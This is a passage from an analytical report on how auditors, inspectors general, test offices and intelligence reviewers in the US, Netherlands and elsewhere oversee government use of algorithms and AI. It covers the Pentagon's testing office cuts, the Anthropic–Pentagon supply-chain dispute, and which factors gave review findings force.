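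Testing outputs would not always have been difficult. At Veterans Affairs, the inspectors could have run the shared clinical prompts on a set of appointment transcripts and asked doctors to mark what the drafts invented or left out. The team behind the January warning included a doctor, a psychologist and a social worker. At the IRS, employees review every refund that the software pauses, so reviewers could have used those employees' decisions to count how often it delayed an honest taxpayer's money. The Pentagon has an office that tests weapons and other systems before they enter service, but most civilian departments have no equivalent office to test systems for reviewers.

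The Veterans Affairs inspectors were more careful with their own use of AI than the department was. They used Copilot Chat to go through interview transcripts and other evidence, but only with prompts that colleagues had reviewed and evaluated. They also checked the output against the original material. The department had no comparable process for the prompts its staff used to write clinical notes.

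GAO sometimes examines how a particular model works. In three reports from 2023 and 2024, it made 16 recommendations, including that the IRS improve the design and documentation of AI applications. By December 2025 the IRS had carried out two of the 16.

### Whether "agreed" means "done"

After a department agrees to a recommendation, it and the inspector general still have to decide when the recommendation counts as finished. At Agriculture, the inspector general first accepts a "management decision", meaning the department's plan and timetable. The department then has a year to take "final action", and its technology office sends proof of this to the department's own chief financial officer. For the AI list, the required proof is a copy of the new checklist, which would not show whether the list was complete.

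The Department of Veterans Affairs' inspector general keeps a public tracking page for each report. In June 2026, the page for *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* listed all three recommendations as open, as one would expect so soon after publication.

GAO's first large review of civilian AI is old enough to be a better test. In December 2023 it made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies, after finding errors or gaps in 15 of the 20 AI lists it examined. The agencies' replies and GAO's later findings appear on the status page for GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023). By July 2025 the agencies had implemented four, and the other 31 were still marked open in April 2026. Sorting the recommendations by the agencies' first response gives this result:

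| First response | Recommendations | Implemented |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed | 25 | 3 |
| Partly agreed | 3 | 0 |
| Disagreed | 2 | 1 |
| Took no position | 5 | 0 |
| Total | 35 | 4 |

Agencies had completed only 12% of the recommendations they fully agreed with. They had given target dates of January 2025 or earlier for about half of those still open.

Even the four successes are modest. Two were an inventory of job-rotation programmes for federal employees and a report on using those programmes to spread AI expertise. The third was a set of plans that the Transportation Department sent to OMB. The fourth was a recommendation that OMB publish a roadmap for its AI guidance. President Biden's executive order on AI satisfied this recommendation about six weeks before GAO published its report. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, but GAO still counts the recommendation as implemented.

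The low total may understate what agencies have done, since most of GAO's status notes date from 2024. Some agencies may see little point in finishing work based on rules that a new administration has replaced. One open recommendation is addressed to the US Agency for International Development, which the government closed in 2025. But GAO has good reason to keep some items open. The Department of Homeland Security submitted a new AI list that still had gaps, and the Environmental Protection Agency reported that it had updated its list but sent no copy. Because GAO requires evidence, its count is more reliable than the Dutch audit court's monitoring, which depends on ministries' own answers.

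The 2026 reviews also found problems with AI lists while recommendations to correct those lists were still open. Agriculture had agreed to bring its list into line with federal instructions and expected to finish by December 2024. Seventeen months after that date, its inspector general could not verify that the list was complete. GAO had given the same advice to the Treasury, which includes the IRS, and then found the flawed and missing entries at the IRS. Meanwhile, the number of AI uses reported by 11 agencies rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024, according to GAO.

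### The dismissals of January 2025

On 24 January 2025, four days after taking office, Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general, according to the Washington Examiner's *Federal judge declines to reinstate eight inspectors general fired by Trump*. They learned of it from a two-sentence email that cited "changing priorities". Their departments then cut off their access to offices, devices and networks.

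Trump had not given Congress 30 days' notice of the dismissals or specific reasons for each one. Eight of the inspectors general sued in February, including Phyllis Fong of Agriculture and Michael Missal of Veterans Affairs. They asked the court to declare the dismissals ineffective and let them return to work, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*.

"Changing priorities" is a weak reason for replacing inspectors general, whose job is to find waste and misconduct whatever the president's priorities are. Congress also could not tell from it whether any of those dismissed had performed badly. A new president may still reasonably want different people in senior posts. Ronald Reagan dismissed the inspectors general when he took office in 1981, though he later rehired some of them.

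#### A breach without reinstatement

On 24 September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes found that Trump had violated the Inspector General Act, but she refused to reinstate the eight inspectors general he had fired. Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025) reports that she did not consider losing 30 days in the job to be the "irreparable harm" that such an order requires. If she had reinstated them, the president could have sent Congress the proper notice and dismissed them again a month later.

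The protection is weak because the law regulates how a president dismisses an inspector general but does not limit the decision itself. A court that finds a breach therefore has little to restore. At a hearing in March, Reyes had been uncomfortable with letting the president break the law without consequence. Her ruling came close to allowing that, although the plaintiffs might still win back pay.

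Reyes also put off deciding whether the plaintiffs were entitled to any other remedy until the Supreme Court reviewed *Trump v. Slaughter*, a dispute over the president's power to dismiss a member of the Federal Trade Commission. The inspectors general's case was still open in July 2026. Trump had nominated successors to four of the eight plaintiffs by May 2025, and one of them, Cheryl Mason, became inspector general of Veterans Affairs.

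#### Whether the dismissals affected AI reviews

There is no direct evidence that the dismissals stopped or softened a review of AI. Two of the offices whose inspectors general were dismissed produced the critical reports on Agriculture and Veterans Affairs. The Veterans Affairs inspector general's office began its review after the dismissals and criticised officials for putting speed ahead of safeguards.

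But these reports were a fairly mild test of independence, because in both cases the inspectors judged a department by the Trump White House's own AI memorandum. The Veterans Affairs inspectors noted that the department's reluctance to add safeguards matched the memorandum's call to cut bureaucracy, but they used the same memorandum to argue that the department needed to do more.

GAO, whose head the president cannot dismiss, made the finding most awkward for the administration, which was that staff cuts had damaged the IRS's ability to use and oversee AI. At least one inspector general's office was also still willing to criticise the cuts. The inspector general for tax administration had already reported in August 2025 that the IRS dismissed probationary employees without following its own procedures or considering how well each had performed.

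A dismissal could also influence which subjects an inspector general chooses to review. Published reports are not enough to rule this out, because an office produces no report on a review it decides not to begin.

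## Reviewing the AI of military and intelligence agencies

Secrecy makes a reviewer's findings easier to ignore. The Dutch probation service paused OXREC on the day the inspectors published their report. A reviewer of an intelligence agency may have to cut the details that would cause such a reaction, or send them only to a minister and a few members of parliament who can't discuss them in public.

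Secrecy also means that few people know enough to complain. Robodebt's victims at least received a letter demanding money, but if an intelligence service's software flags someone's messages, he will probably never find out. If the software wrongly ranks him as a terrorism risk, he may notice only that border officers keep stopping him, which could have many other causes.

A reviewer with a security clearance can still discover a great deal, perhaps more than Australia's ombudsman could in 2017. But it is hard to get the agency to act on the findings when neither newspapers nor victims are pressing it to change. The reviewer's legal powers therefore matter more than they would in a review of a benefits office.

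### The Pentagon's test office

The US army, navy and air force test their own new weapons in combat-like conditions, although they usually want those weapons to pass. After rifles malfunctioned in Vietnam and an anti-aircraft gun called the Sergeant York failed its tests, Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983 to provide an independent judgement.

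The director approves the test plans for major weapons, assesses whether the tests were realistic, and reports the results to the defense secretary and Congress. A major weapon cannot normally enter full production until the director has reported. The director cannot veto the purchase, so the secretary may still buy a weapon that did badly, but Congress will have the director's report.

The president nominates the director of the Pentagon's Operational Test and Evaluation Office and the Senate confirms the choice, according to MeriTalk's *DoD Downsizing Operational Test and Evaluation Office*. But the defense secretary controls the office's staff and budget. Like the inspectors general whom President Trump dismissed in January 2025, the office reviews the department it belongs to.

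The office judges how systems perform, which most of the civilian auditors did not. Its results for the year to September 2025 appear in DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026):

| What the office judged | Passed in 2025 | Passed in 2016–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective: can it carry out its missions in combat conditions? | 4 of 11 (36%) | 89 of 167 (53%) |
| Suitable: is it reliable, available and safe to use? | 3 of 13 (23%) | 77 of 159 (48%) |
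| Survivable: can it withstand attack, including hacking? | 6 of 12 (50%) | 40 of 132 (30%) |

The numbers for a single year are too small to show a trend, and some of the systems that did not pass were partly effective or suitable. Still, they show that the office is willing to tell Congress that expensive weapons don't work properly. It also criticised the tests, judging them fully adequate for only 16 of 26 systems.

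#### What the office has reported on AI

According to DOT&E's *2024 Annual Report*, the complexity of software and AI models "cannot be adequately tested in dedicated operational tests alone". If an AI system that identifies enemy vehicles makes no mistakes in 30 live trials, for example, its true error rate could still be almost 10%, because a system that errs 9.5% of the time has a 5% chance of completing 30 trials without a mistake (0.905^30 ≈ 0.05). To show with the same confidence that the error rate is below 1%, testers would need 299 faultless trials. They might also need a separate series of trials for each of snow, smoke and new camouflage, and could have to start again after the model is updated.

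The office therefore wants to combine live tests with simulations and with data from a system's development and later use. This is sensible as long as somebody checks the simulations against physical tests. The office refused to approve two test documents in 2025 because the military had not set aside enough resources for such checks.

The office has also been open about what testers lack. In January 2025, *Top DOD weapons testers challenged by next-generation warfare* (Bertuca, 2025) reported the office's warning that testers did not have the right facilities, tools or expertise for AI and other new technologies. A year later, the office was still asking for staff skilled in software integration and data analysis to measure the performance and risk of AI-enabled systems. It also wanted simulated test ranges for autonomous systems.

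The public record contains too little information to judge how well the military's AI works. The office's totals do not separate AI-enabled systems from other weapons. In 2025 it completed a report for a Senate committee about testing whether AI systems can survive attack, but the summary of its work for Congress lists only the report's title and its status, "complete".

#### The staff cuts of 2025

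On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 service members. In his memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), he blamed "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" for slowing the delivery of weapons to troops. He also ended the office's contractor support and predicted savings of more than $300 million a year, according to The Washington Times (2025).

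Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026), citing a GAO audit, reports that the office had 126 authorised civilian posts before the memo, 106 of them filled. Adding up GAO's breakdown by area shows that authorised civilian posts fell to 30 in June 2025, then rose to 45 in January 2026.

The audit, GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), found that the cuts had reduced the office's capacity for oversight. Staff took on more programmes, some in fields they didn't know. Ending a support contract interrupted their access to test data for about two months, because a contractor managed the data. They also lost some of the secure rooms where they could work on classified programmes.

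The number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025. The cuts explain at most part of that fall, since the Pentagon had cancelled some programmes and the office had merged others. But the office also decided that some programmes no longer needed oversight.

The gap is larger for weapons that the Pentagon buys through a fast-track procedure, the middle tier of acquisition. In February 2026 the office oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 such efforts, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Staff told GAO that the armed forces could use the procedure to avoid some tests. GAO suggested that Congress consider whether the law should explicitly require the office to oversee these programmes. New AI systems could easily go without the office's oversight, because the procedure is meant to put new technology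 into use quickly.

Hegseth's case for the cuts has some support outside his department. Former officials told Defense One (*Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office*, 2025) that the cuts might weaken the office's second opinions without affecting safety, because the armed forces would go on testing. That offers some reassurance that tests will take place, but less that anyone outside the armed forces will say so when a test was too easy.

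In an August 2026 letter published by Senator Warren's office (2026), members of Congress objected that as of May 2026 the Pentagon had still produced no analysis to justify the cuts. Congress had meanwhile passed a law requiring the secretary to request enough money for the office to do its job, but the members argue that this isn't happening.

So far the evidence of harm is mainly warnings from the office's staff, who have an interest in keeping their jobs but also know the work best. GAO did not report any specific weapon that reached troops with a fault because of the cuts. Such a fault would be hard to find, since the staff fear that nobody will document it.

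#### The reports leave the website

By 31 July 2026 the office had removed all its unclassified annual reports from its public website. The official reason was concern that adversaries could use AI to exploit the reports, according to the Ukrainian outlet 24 Канал's *Пентагон закрыл доступ к отчетам об испытаниях оружия* (2026). Readers now need a special access card to see them.

The concern is plausible, because a model could read decades of reports and compile scattered remarks into a list of weaknesses much faster than human analysts could. But removing old reports achieves little when adversaries have had years to copy them. The Project On Government Oversight, a campaign group, has put copies online (POGO, 2026). The Pentagon's reason is stronger for future reports, although the office could already protect sensitive findings by putting them in a classified version.

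*Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) describes a letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, who want the public reports restored. They cite a law requiring the director to give Congress an unclassified version of any classified report. That wording guarantees Congress a copy but does not guarantee that the public can read it. Lawmakers can still use the findings, while outside engineers, journalists and soldiers' families can no longer get them from the office.

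### The Dutch intelligence reviewers

The Netherlands gives its reviewers stronger powers over two intelligence services, the civilian AIVD and the military MIVD. Before the services use certain intrusive methods, such as hacking and interception, a minister must give permission, and a board called TIB then decides whether that permission is lawful. A second body, CTIVD, reviews what the services do and has direct access to their systems.

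Only some of their decisions bind the services:

| Decision | Who makes it | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a minister's permission for hacking or interception is lawful | TIB | Yes |
| Whether the services may keep certain bulk data for longer | The minister, subject to review by CTIVD | Yes |
| Whether a person's complaint is justified | CTIVD's complaints division | Yes |
| Whether the services' general practices are lawful | CTIVD | No |

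A temporary law that took effect in 2024 gave CTIVD binding review of bulk data. It also lets the minister appeal to the Council of State, the highest general administrative court, against CTIVD's binding decisions and against TIB's rulings in the investigations the law covers. Appeals also help the reviewers, because a minister who loses in court will find it hard to keep calling the decision unreasonable.

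The complaints division can order a service to stop an investigation or destroy data, but for the reasons given above, few people will know when to ask for such an order. Most of what the public learns therefore comes from CTIVD's general investigations, whose recommendations the ministers may decline. In 2024, for example, the ministers fully accepted only two of the three recommendations in a report on online undercover agents, according to AIVD and MIVD's *Aanbieding toezichtsrapport 79 over de inzet van virtuele agenten* (2024).

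#### What CTIVD has published on automated analysis

A new intelligence law with rules for automated data analysis took effect in May 2018. Between January and March 2019, CTIVD examined how the services applied those rules in their regular work. It estimated where they risked breaking the law and used that estimate to decide what to inspect next. It then checked a sample of automated analyses for its *Voortgangsrapportage III*.

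CTIVD (2021) next examined the services' use of commercial software that searches many open sources at once. It tested that use against the rules on automated analysis and on the reliability and accuracy of data. CTIVD completed the report on 22 December 2021, and it was public by 8 February 2022, when AIVD's *CTIVD-rapport NR 74 over Automated OSINT* (2022) linked to it along with the ministers' response.

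The most recent investigation concerned bulk datasets, which much of this analysis uses. A bulk dataset can contain millions of lines of personal data, mostly about people whom the services are not investigating and never will. An analyst might use one to find the name behind a telephone number or to look for unknown threats. CTIVD's *Toezichtrapport over verwerking van bulkdatasets door de AIVD en MIVD* (2026) warns that AI could make such data more useful and also intrude further on people's privacy.

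The services must decide how sensitive each dataset is and restrict access accordingly. CTIVD found several cases in which employees could open restricted data without authorisation or after it had ended, and ruled this unlawful. The services had also failed to recognise some collections as bulk datasets, and nobody had central control over where all the data were. CTIVD considered the legal safeguards adequate and attributed the problems to how the services carried them out.

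After eighteen months, the services need the minister's permission to keep a bulk dataset for another year if they obtained it through hacking or another special power. CTIVD's binding review applies to these extensions. For data obtained through general powers, the services themselves periodically decide whether to delete it. Whether a dataset faces a binding check therefore depends on how the services acquired it, even among equally sensitive datasets.

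CTIVD published the whole report, without a classified version or annex. It could probably do this because the faults concerned access rights, review deadlines and record-keeping, which it could describe without revealing an operation. The ministers replied within about a month. According to AIVD and MIVD (2026), the services are building software that will automatically end an employee's access when the permission ends. This is a better remedy than another instruction to staff, though only a later inspection can show whether it works.

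#### Where prior approval helps less

TIB's approval works well for a single act, such as breaking into a particular server, because the board can weigh the reason for it against the intrusion. Approval is harder to apply to AI because a service may obtain data this year and analyse them next year with a model that did not exist when TIB approved the hack. CTIVD examines how the services use data after acquiring them, so it is better placed to notice the change.

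In these investigations, CTIVD judges lawfulness. An automated analysis can be lawful and still identify the wrong people, and the published findings are too limited to show how often that happens. The Dutch system offers good evidence that outsiders can inspect secret databases and publish what they find, but much less evidence about whether they can test a secret AI model.

### Anthropic's limits and the Pentagon's objection

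A supplier can also try to restrict how a government uses AI. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had loosened its terms for national security customers. Its contracts still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts from the court's opinion.

In January 2026 Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to accept the term. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a significant supply-chain risk, and on 6 March the department ordered Claude's removal within 180 days.

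#### The case for each side

The Pentagon argues that it need not depend on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential military operations (Eastman, 2026, *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*). The argument is a serious one, because a commander can't stop in the middle of an operation to ask a company's lawyers whether a drone counts as autonomous. Limits set by a company are also open to a democratic objection, since voters can remove a government but have no say over a company's terms of service.

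Anthropic mainly disputes the use of a security law against a company that has shown no hostility. It argues in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also says in the petition that Hegseth skipped the notice and the chance to respond that Congress required. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* describes the company's wider warning that businesses could be punished for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

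The two positions conflict less than they seem. The Pentagon could have declined to buy Claude, and its need for dependable suppliers would justify that choice. The designation went further because it also covered contractors that build Claude into the department's systems. Whether the department needed to go that far depends on how much damage a supplier's restrictions could do when its model is built into another company's product, and outsiders have little evidence on that.

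#### The rulings

On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the department's view of the risk, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic argues in its petition that this decision conflicts with a ruling by a federal court in California on a parallel designation.

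Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the Washington case. Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, published on the legal site Lawfare on 20 November, that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast. The September ruling stands for now.

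### Who could check that the limits hold

Had the Pentagon accepted Anthropic's terms, somebody would still have had to check that it kept to them. The company could not reliably do this itself, because it may see little of what happens on a classified network. The existing public bodies each have part of what the job requires:

| Body | What it could examine | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon inspector general | Records of how staff used a model | The secretary can stop an inquiry on national security grounds |
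| GAO | The same records, often at Congress's request | It can only recommend changes |
| DOT&E | Whether a weapon can attack without human approval | It mainly judges weapons before full production, not their later use |
| The Pentagon's responsible-AI office | Whether units follow the department's AI policies | It belongs to the department and has few staff |

The inspector general looks the most suitable because the office can demand internal records. But inspectors general usually check whether contractors have kept their promises to the department, and here the office would have to check whether the department had kept its promise to a contractor. The office's published work on AI has also been limited to reviewing documents. The DoD Inspector General set out to evaluate both the Pentagon's AI strategy and its purchase and development of AI products, but narrowed the evaluation to strategy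 and policy after finding gaps in governance, and published it with redactions.

The responsible-AI office is in a weaker position. In 2022 the Pentagon assigned it to oversee the military's responsible use of AI, but by February 2026 it had filled only three of its ten authorised posts, according to another GAO review reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).

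A reviewer would need clearer rules than the two prohibitions. Suppose an agency buys the location records of a million phones and asks a model to list those that visited a certain mosque. One lawyer might call this mass surveillance of Americans, while another might call it analysis of a lawful purchase. The reviewer would need an agreed definition of mass surveillance, and logs showing what staff asked the model to do and which data it could reach. For autonomous weapons, the logs would have to record who approved each attack and how long that person had to decide, since half a second may be too little time to exercise judgment.

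"Any lawful use" simplifies review in one respect, because the reviewer only has to apply the law. But it also leaves the law as the only limit, so the public depends more on the bodies that check whether secret uses are lawful. In the Netherlands, CTIVD could check this inside the services' own systems. None of the four American bodies in the table can order the Pentagon to stop using a model, and the public record does not show whether any of them has examined how the Pentagon used Claude.

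## What gave findings force and what left them ignored

A reviewer's legal powers are a poor guide to what its findings achieved. The table's ratings, from low to high, are rough judgements. "Skill" means how far the reviewer examined the system itself and not just its paperwork. "Order possible" means the reviewer could issue a binding order.

| Review | Independence | Access | Skill | Publicity | Consequence in law | Follow-up | What changed |
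|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt, 2017 | Medium | Low | Low | Low | Advice | Medium | Nothing; the scheme resumed |
| Australian welfare penalties, 2025 | Medium | Medium | Medium | High | Advice | High | Agencies accepted the advice; the cancellations had already stopped |
| Swedish parental benefit, inspectorate, 2018 | Low | High | High | High | Advice | Low | The agency rejected the finding and kept scoring |
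| Swedish parental benefit, data protection authority, 2025 | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Order possible | Low | The agency withdrew the model before any ruling |
| Dutch tax administration, 2021–22 | High | High | Medium | High | Fines | Medium | The practices had already ended |
| Nine Dutch algorithms, 2022 | High | High | Medium | High | Advice | Low | Promises, with unknown results |
| OXREC, 2025–26 | Low | High | High | High | Advice | Medium | The service paused the model on publication day |
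| Europol's old data, 2022 | High | High | Medium | High | Binding order | Medium | Some deletion, then a new law |
| Europol's planned systems, 2021–24 | High | High | Medium | Low | Order possible | Medium | Seven models halted, young children excluded from another system |
| US agencies' AI lists, 2023 | High | High | Low | High | Advice | High | Four of 35 recommendations implemented |
| Chat tools in US veterans' hospitals, 2026 | Medium | High | Medium | High | Advice | High | Guidance promised by April 2027 |
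| Dutch intelligence services' bulk data, 2026 | High | High | Medium | High | Advice | Too early | The services are building automatic limits on access |

### Where each explanation breaks

The Swedish parental benefit model and OXREC have almost identical ratings. In both cases, an inspectorate under a ministry obtained revealing material, tested the model, published an unfavourable result and could only give advice. The Swedish agency kept scoring parents for seven years, while the Dutch probation service stopped using OXREC when the report came out. Independence, access, skill and legal force therefore can't explain the difference.

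Three other things might explain the difference between the two cases. The fault in the Dutch case was harder to dispute, courts were relying on OXREC's scores, and the probation service could easily work without them. Two cases are too few to show which of these mattered most.

Binding power does not explain why some findings had force and others were ignored. Legislators overrode the European supervisor's binding order to Europol, while use of OXREC stopped without such an order. But the supervisor had more success with systems that Europol was still planning, and binding powers helped the Dutch data protection authority get information from the tax administration.

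Publicity seems to have determined when the probation service paused OXREC, and it may have helped to end the Swedish scoring. But the Swedish inspectorate had published its finding in 2018, so publication alone was not enough. Europol's planned systems are the clearest evidence that findings can have an effect without publicity, because they changed while the reviewer's opinions were still confidential.

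Follow-up alone did little to get agencies to act. GAO, the US audit office, asks for proof of each change, yet agencies carried out only 12% of the AI recommendations they had fully agreed with and 10% of the rest. An agency's agreement therefore barely predicted whether it would carry out a recommendation.

The best findings depended on access to evidence. The Dutch inspectors needed OXREC's code, and the Swedish inspectors needed the results of random checks. Australia's ombudsman already had the damaging legal advice on Robodebt when the 2017 report came out, but lacked the willingness to use it. None of the six questions covers whether a checking body is willing to use the evidence it has.

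#### The price of obeying

In these cases, how much an agency stood to lose by complying predicts its response better than any single power its overseer held. The Dutch probation service could pause OXREC and still give advice, and Europol could drop models it had never used. But ending Robodebt meant repaying money the government had already collected, and obeying the deletion order meant giving up data that police forces wanted for their investigations.

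The American lists of AI systems are the exception. Correcting a list takes little work, but more than two years after GAO's report, most agencies still had not finished. Agencies with incomplete lists faced few consequences, so they could put the work off. An agency's decision therefore seems to depend on how the effort of complying compares with the consequences of ignoring the reviewer.

### When governments regulate governments

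Konisky and Teodoro's theory also assumes that an organisation obeys a rule if compliance costs less than the expected cost of a violation. Compliance is often more expensive for a public body because its managers need political approval to raise money. The head of a city water utility who wants a new treatment plant may have to persuade elected officials to raise charges, while a private company can more easily pass the cost on to customers.

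A public body also has less to lose from a violation, since regulators are less likely to punish it and politicians or courts are more likely to rescue it. Punishing a public agency is a poor use of regulators' effort if the agency will probably get the penalty overturned.

The researchers tested the predictions that public bodies break rules more often than private ones and that regulators punish them less severely. They used records from 2000 to 2011 for 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals, and records from 2010 to 2013 for 4,277 water utilities that each served at least 10,000 people. Their statistical models separated the effect of ownership from the effects of state, year, facility size, earlier violations, and poverty and unemployment in the surrounding county.

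The differences they found are real but mostly small:

| Measure | Average | Difference for public bodies |
|---|---|---|
| Power plants and hospitals breaking the air law in a year | About 11% | +1 percentage point |
| Those with serious or persistent air violations | About 5% | +1 percentage point |
| Health violations per water utility per year | 0.15 | +0.02 |
| Monitoring violations per water utility per year | 0.69 | +0.18 |

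Monitoring violations, such as failing to take water samples often enough, are the best evidence for the theory because they are mostly the managers' fault. A utility can exceed a health limit, by contrast, because its river is polluted.

The evidence on punishment is weaker because only the gap of about five percentage points in fines under the air law is clearly more than chance. Konisky and Teodoro argue that their result for formal action against water utilities still counts because their data cover almost every large utility. Their argument is only partly convincing. Complete data remove the risk of an unrepresentative sample, but chance can still affect which violations a regulator pursues.

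An earlier study by Wallsten and Kosec found little difference between public and private water systems. Konisky and Teodoro reply that its detailed results show several differences and broadly agree with their own findings. Konisky warned against simplistic conclusions, according to Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015).

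#### How far the results apply to algorithms

About 95% of the public water utilities and 87% of the public power plants belonged to local governments, while their regulators were state or federal. A ministry's inspectorate has a different relationship with an agency under the same ministry. The theory also assumes that the regulator knows about every violation, but reviewers of algorithms often have to find violations first, and the reviewed body may be hiding them.

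The theory fits Europol's deletion order well, because Europol had much to lose by obeying and its allies were able to change the law. It also fits OXREC, which was easy to pause and would have been awkward to defend in court. But it treats compliance as a deliberate calculation, so it explains less about the Australian officials who didn't notice that one word in the law had changed.

#### What happened when Britain cut back on fines

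From 2022 to 2024, Britain's data protection authority mostly reprimanded public bodies publicly instead of fining them, which came close to testing whether fines matter to governments. In the largest case, it reprimanded the Department for Education instead of imposing a proposed fine of just over £10 million, after a third party had used a database of learning records for commercial purposes.

The ICO could not detect a distinct trend in public bodies' behaviour during the trial, partly because investigations take a long time and many of the cases concerned events before the policy began. It also had no comparable group of public bodies that still faced the old fines.

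Eighteen of the 22 central government data protection officers who answered a survey agreed that fines often hurt the victims by reducing budgets for services. But the Department for Work and Pensions said a fine would not directly affect its own frontline services, because the law requires it to serve everyone who qualifies. One data protection officer had avoided publicising the new policy, because staff who thought they could be fined were more likely to follow the rules.

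Research on other kinds of regulation is also mixed. The ICO cites a comparison of workplace safety in Britain, Germany and France between 2008 and 2014, which found no link between frequent sanctions and fewer fatal accidents. Targeted inspections and prevention seemed to work better. The ICO also cites research suggesting that fines deter other organisations as well as the one fined. It found few published studies of public bodies, and most of those were about American institutions.

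### Watchdogs inside the agency

*Offices of Goodness* (Schlanger 2014) examines offices that fall outside peer-agency review because they belong to the agency they are meant to restrain. Congress or a president creates such an office to protect a value that the agency's main mission tends to push aside, such as civil liberties in a security department. Schlanger ran one such office, the civil rights office of the US Department of Homeland Security, from 2010 to 2012. Europol's fundamental rights officer does a similar job.

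Such an office usually can't overrule anyone. According to an earlier version of the article, Schlanger's *Offices of Goodness* (2013), the office's staff can instead join working groups, withhold clearance from a document, investigate complaints, train colleagues and report to Congress. They may still have no influence, or gradually adopt the agency's outlook. Schlanger argues that avoiding both problems depends on outside support, for example from Congress, the courts or campaign groups.

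The study draws largely on four controversies at the author's former department, including one over searches of travellers' laptops. She knew the office from the inside, which gave her insight but also a reason to think well of it. The study does not measure how often such offices change decisions.

Adrian Vermeule, who reviewed the article for the online law journal Jotwell, was more optimistic than Schlanger. He argued that agencies can attend to only a few things at once, so they may neglect a value because nobody mentions it. Someone with no formal power can fix that by raising the subject. But he accepted that such offices may be helpless against deliberate abuse.

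This distinction explains some of the Australian results. An adviser who compared the amended penalty law with the software might have prevented the unlawful cancellations, because the agencies had overlooked the problem. But the department's own lawyers had already raised the problem with Robodebt, so another warning might have changed little.

#### The closure of Schlanger's former office

On 21 March 2025, Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem closed the civil rights office and dismissed most of its 150 staff, according to the investigative newsroom ProPublica. About 600 investigations stopped. The department said the staff had often acted as "internal adversaries" who slowed its work.

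The staff had become more cautious in the weeks before. They hesitated to open politically sensitive cases, and their leaders told them not to start investigations based on news reports. Staff were even told to leave the word "however" out of memos because it might sound combative. This is the "anticipatory obedience" that Europol's supervisor feared, and it didn't save the office. The account relies on eight former officials who spoke anonymously and most likely had strong feelings about losing their jobs.

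The Tahirih Justice Center, a charity that helps immigrant survivors of violence, reported that in May 2025 the department posted a notice saying the office "continues to exist" and would perform its legally required functions. Requiring an office by law evidently doesn't guarantee that it has enough staff.

The closure supports Schlanger's view that these offices depend on outside backing, but they can get results when they have it. After reports that immigration officers had run face recognition searches on millions of Maryland drivers, an investigation by the civil rights office led the immigration agency to accept new oversight.

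### Ranking the six factors

The cases suggest this order of importance for whether a review changes anything:

1. Consequence, if it includes every practical cost of ignoring the finding, such as lost court cases and hostile questions in parliament. Its effect depends on how much it would cost to comply.
2. Access, because the most damaging findings came from material that agencies had not prepared for the reviewer.
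3. Publicity, which works when the people who learn of a finding can use it against the agency.
4. Technical skill, which was essential for OXREC and the Swedish model. But a lawyer could have found the faults in Robodebt and the welfare penalties.
5. Follow-up, which reveals whether an agency kept its promise but gives it little reason to do so.
6. Independence, since two inspectorates under ministries produced some of the most critical technical findings.

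The effect of independence is the least certain. A reviewer that fears for its budget may avoid a subject or remove a sentence from a draft, and outsiders seldom learn of either. The Robodebt draft became public only because a royal commission investigated. Independence may also affect a reviewer's willingness to use its powers, which mattered as much as access in the Robodebt case.

### Four ways a finding failed

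Each way of defeating a reviewer calls for a different remedy:

| What went wrong | Clearest case | What the public could see at the time | What might have helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials deceived the reviewer | Robodebt, 2017 | A reassuring report | Original documents and formal questioning |
| The agency contradicted the reviewer | Swedish parental benefit, 2018 | Both sides' arguments | Data that outsiders could test |
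| Legislators overrode the reviewer | Europol's old data, 2022 | The new law | A court ruling on whether the law was valid |
| The agency agreed but did not act | US agencies' AI lists, 2023 | GAO's status page | A deadline that costs something to miss |

Deception by the agency under review does the most harm, since it can lead the reviewer to back the agency's false account. Direct access to records, which Australia's ombudsman now has, makes deception harder. A reviewer can also recover from being deceived, as the Dutch data protection authority did after the tax administration gave it false answers.

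An agency's challenge to a reviewer's findings can be healthy because reviewers make mistakes. It becomes a problem when only the agency has the evidence, as would have happened in Sweden if the inspectorate had not had a copy.

An override isn't always wrong, and opponents can use it to press their case. Agence Europe reported that the Greens in the European Parliament, who had voted against the Europol reform, called for an urgent debate after the supervisor went to court.

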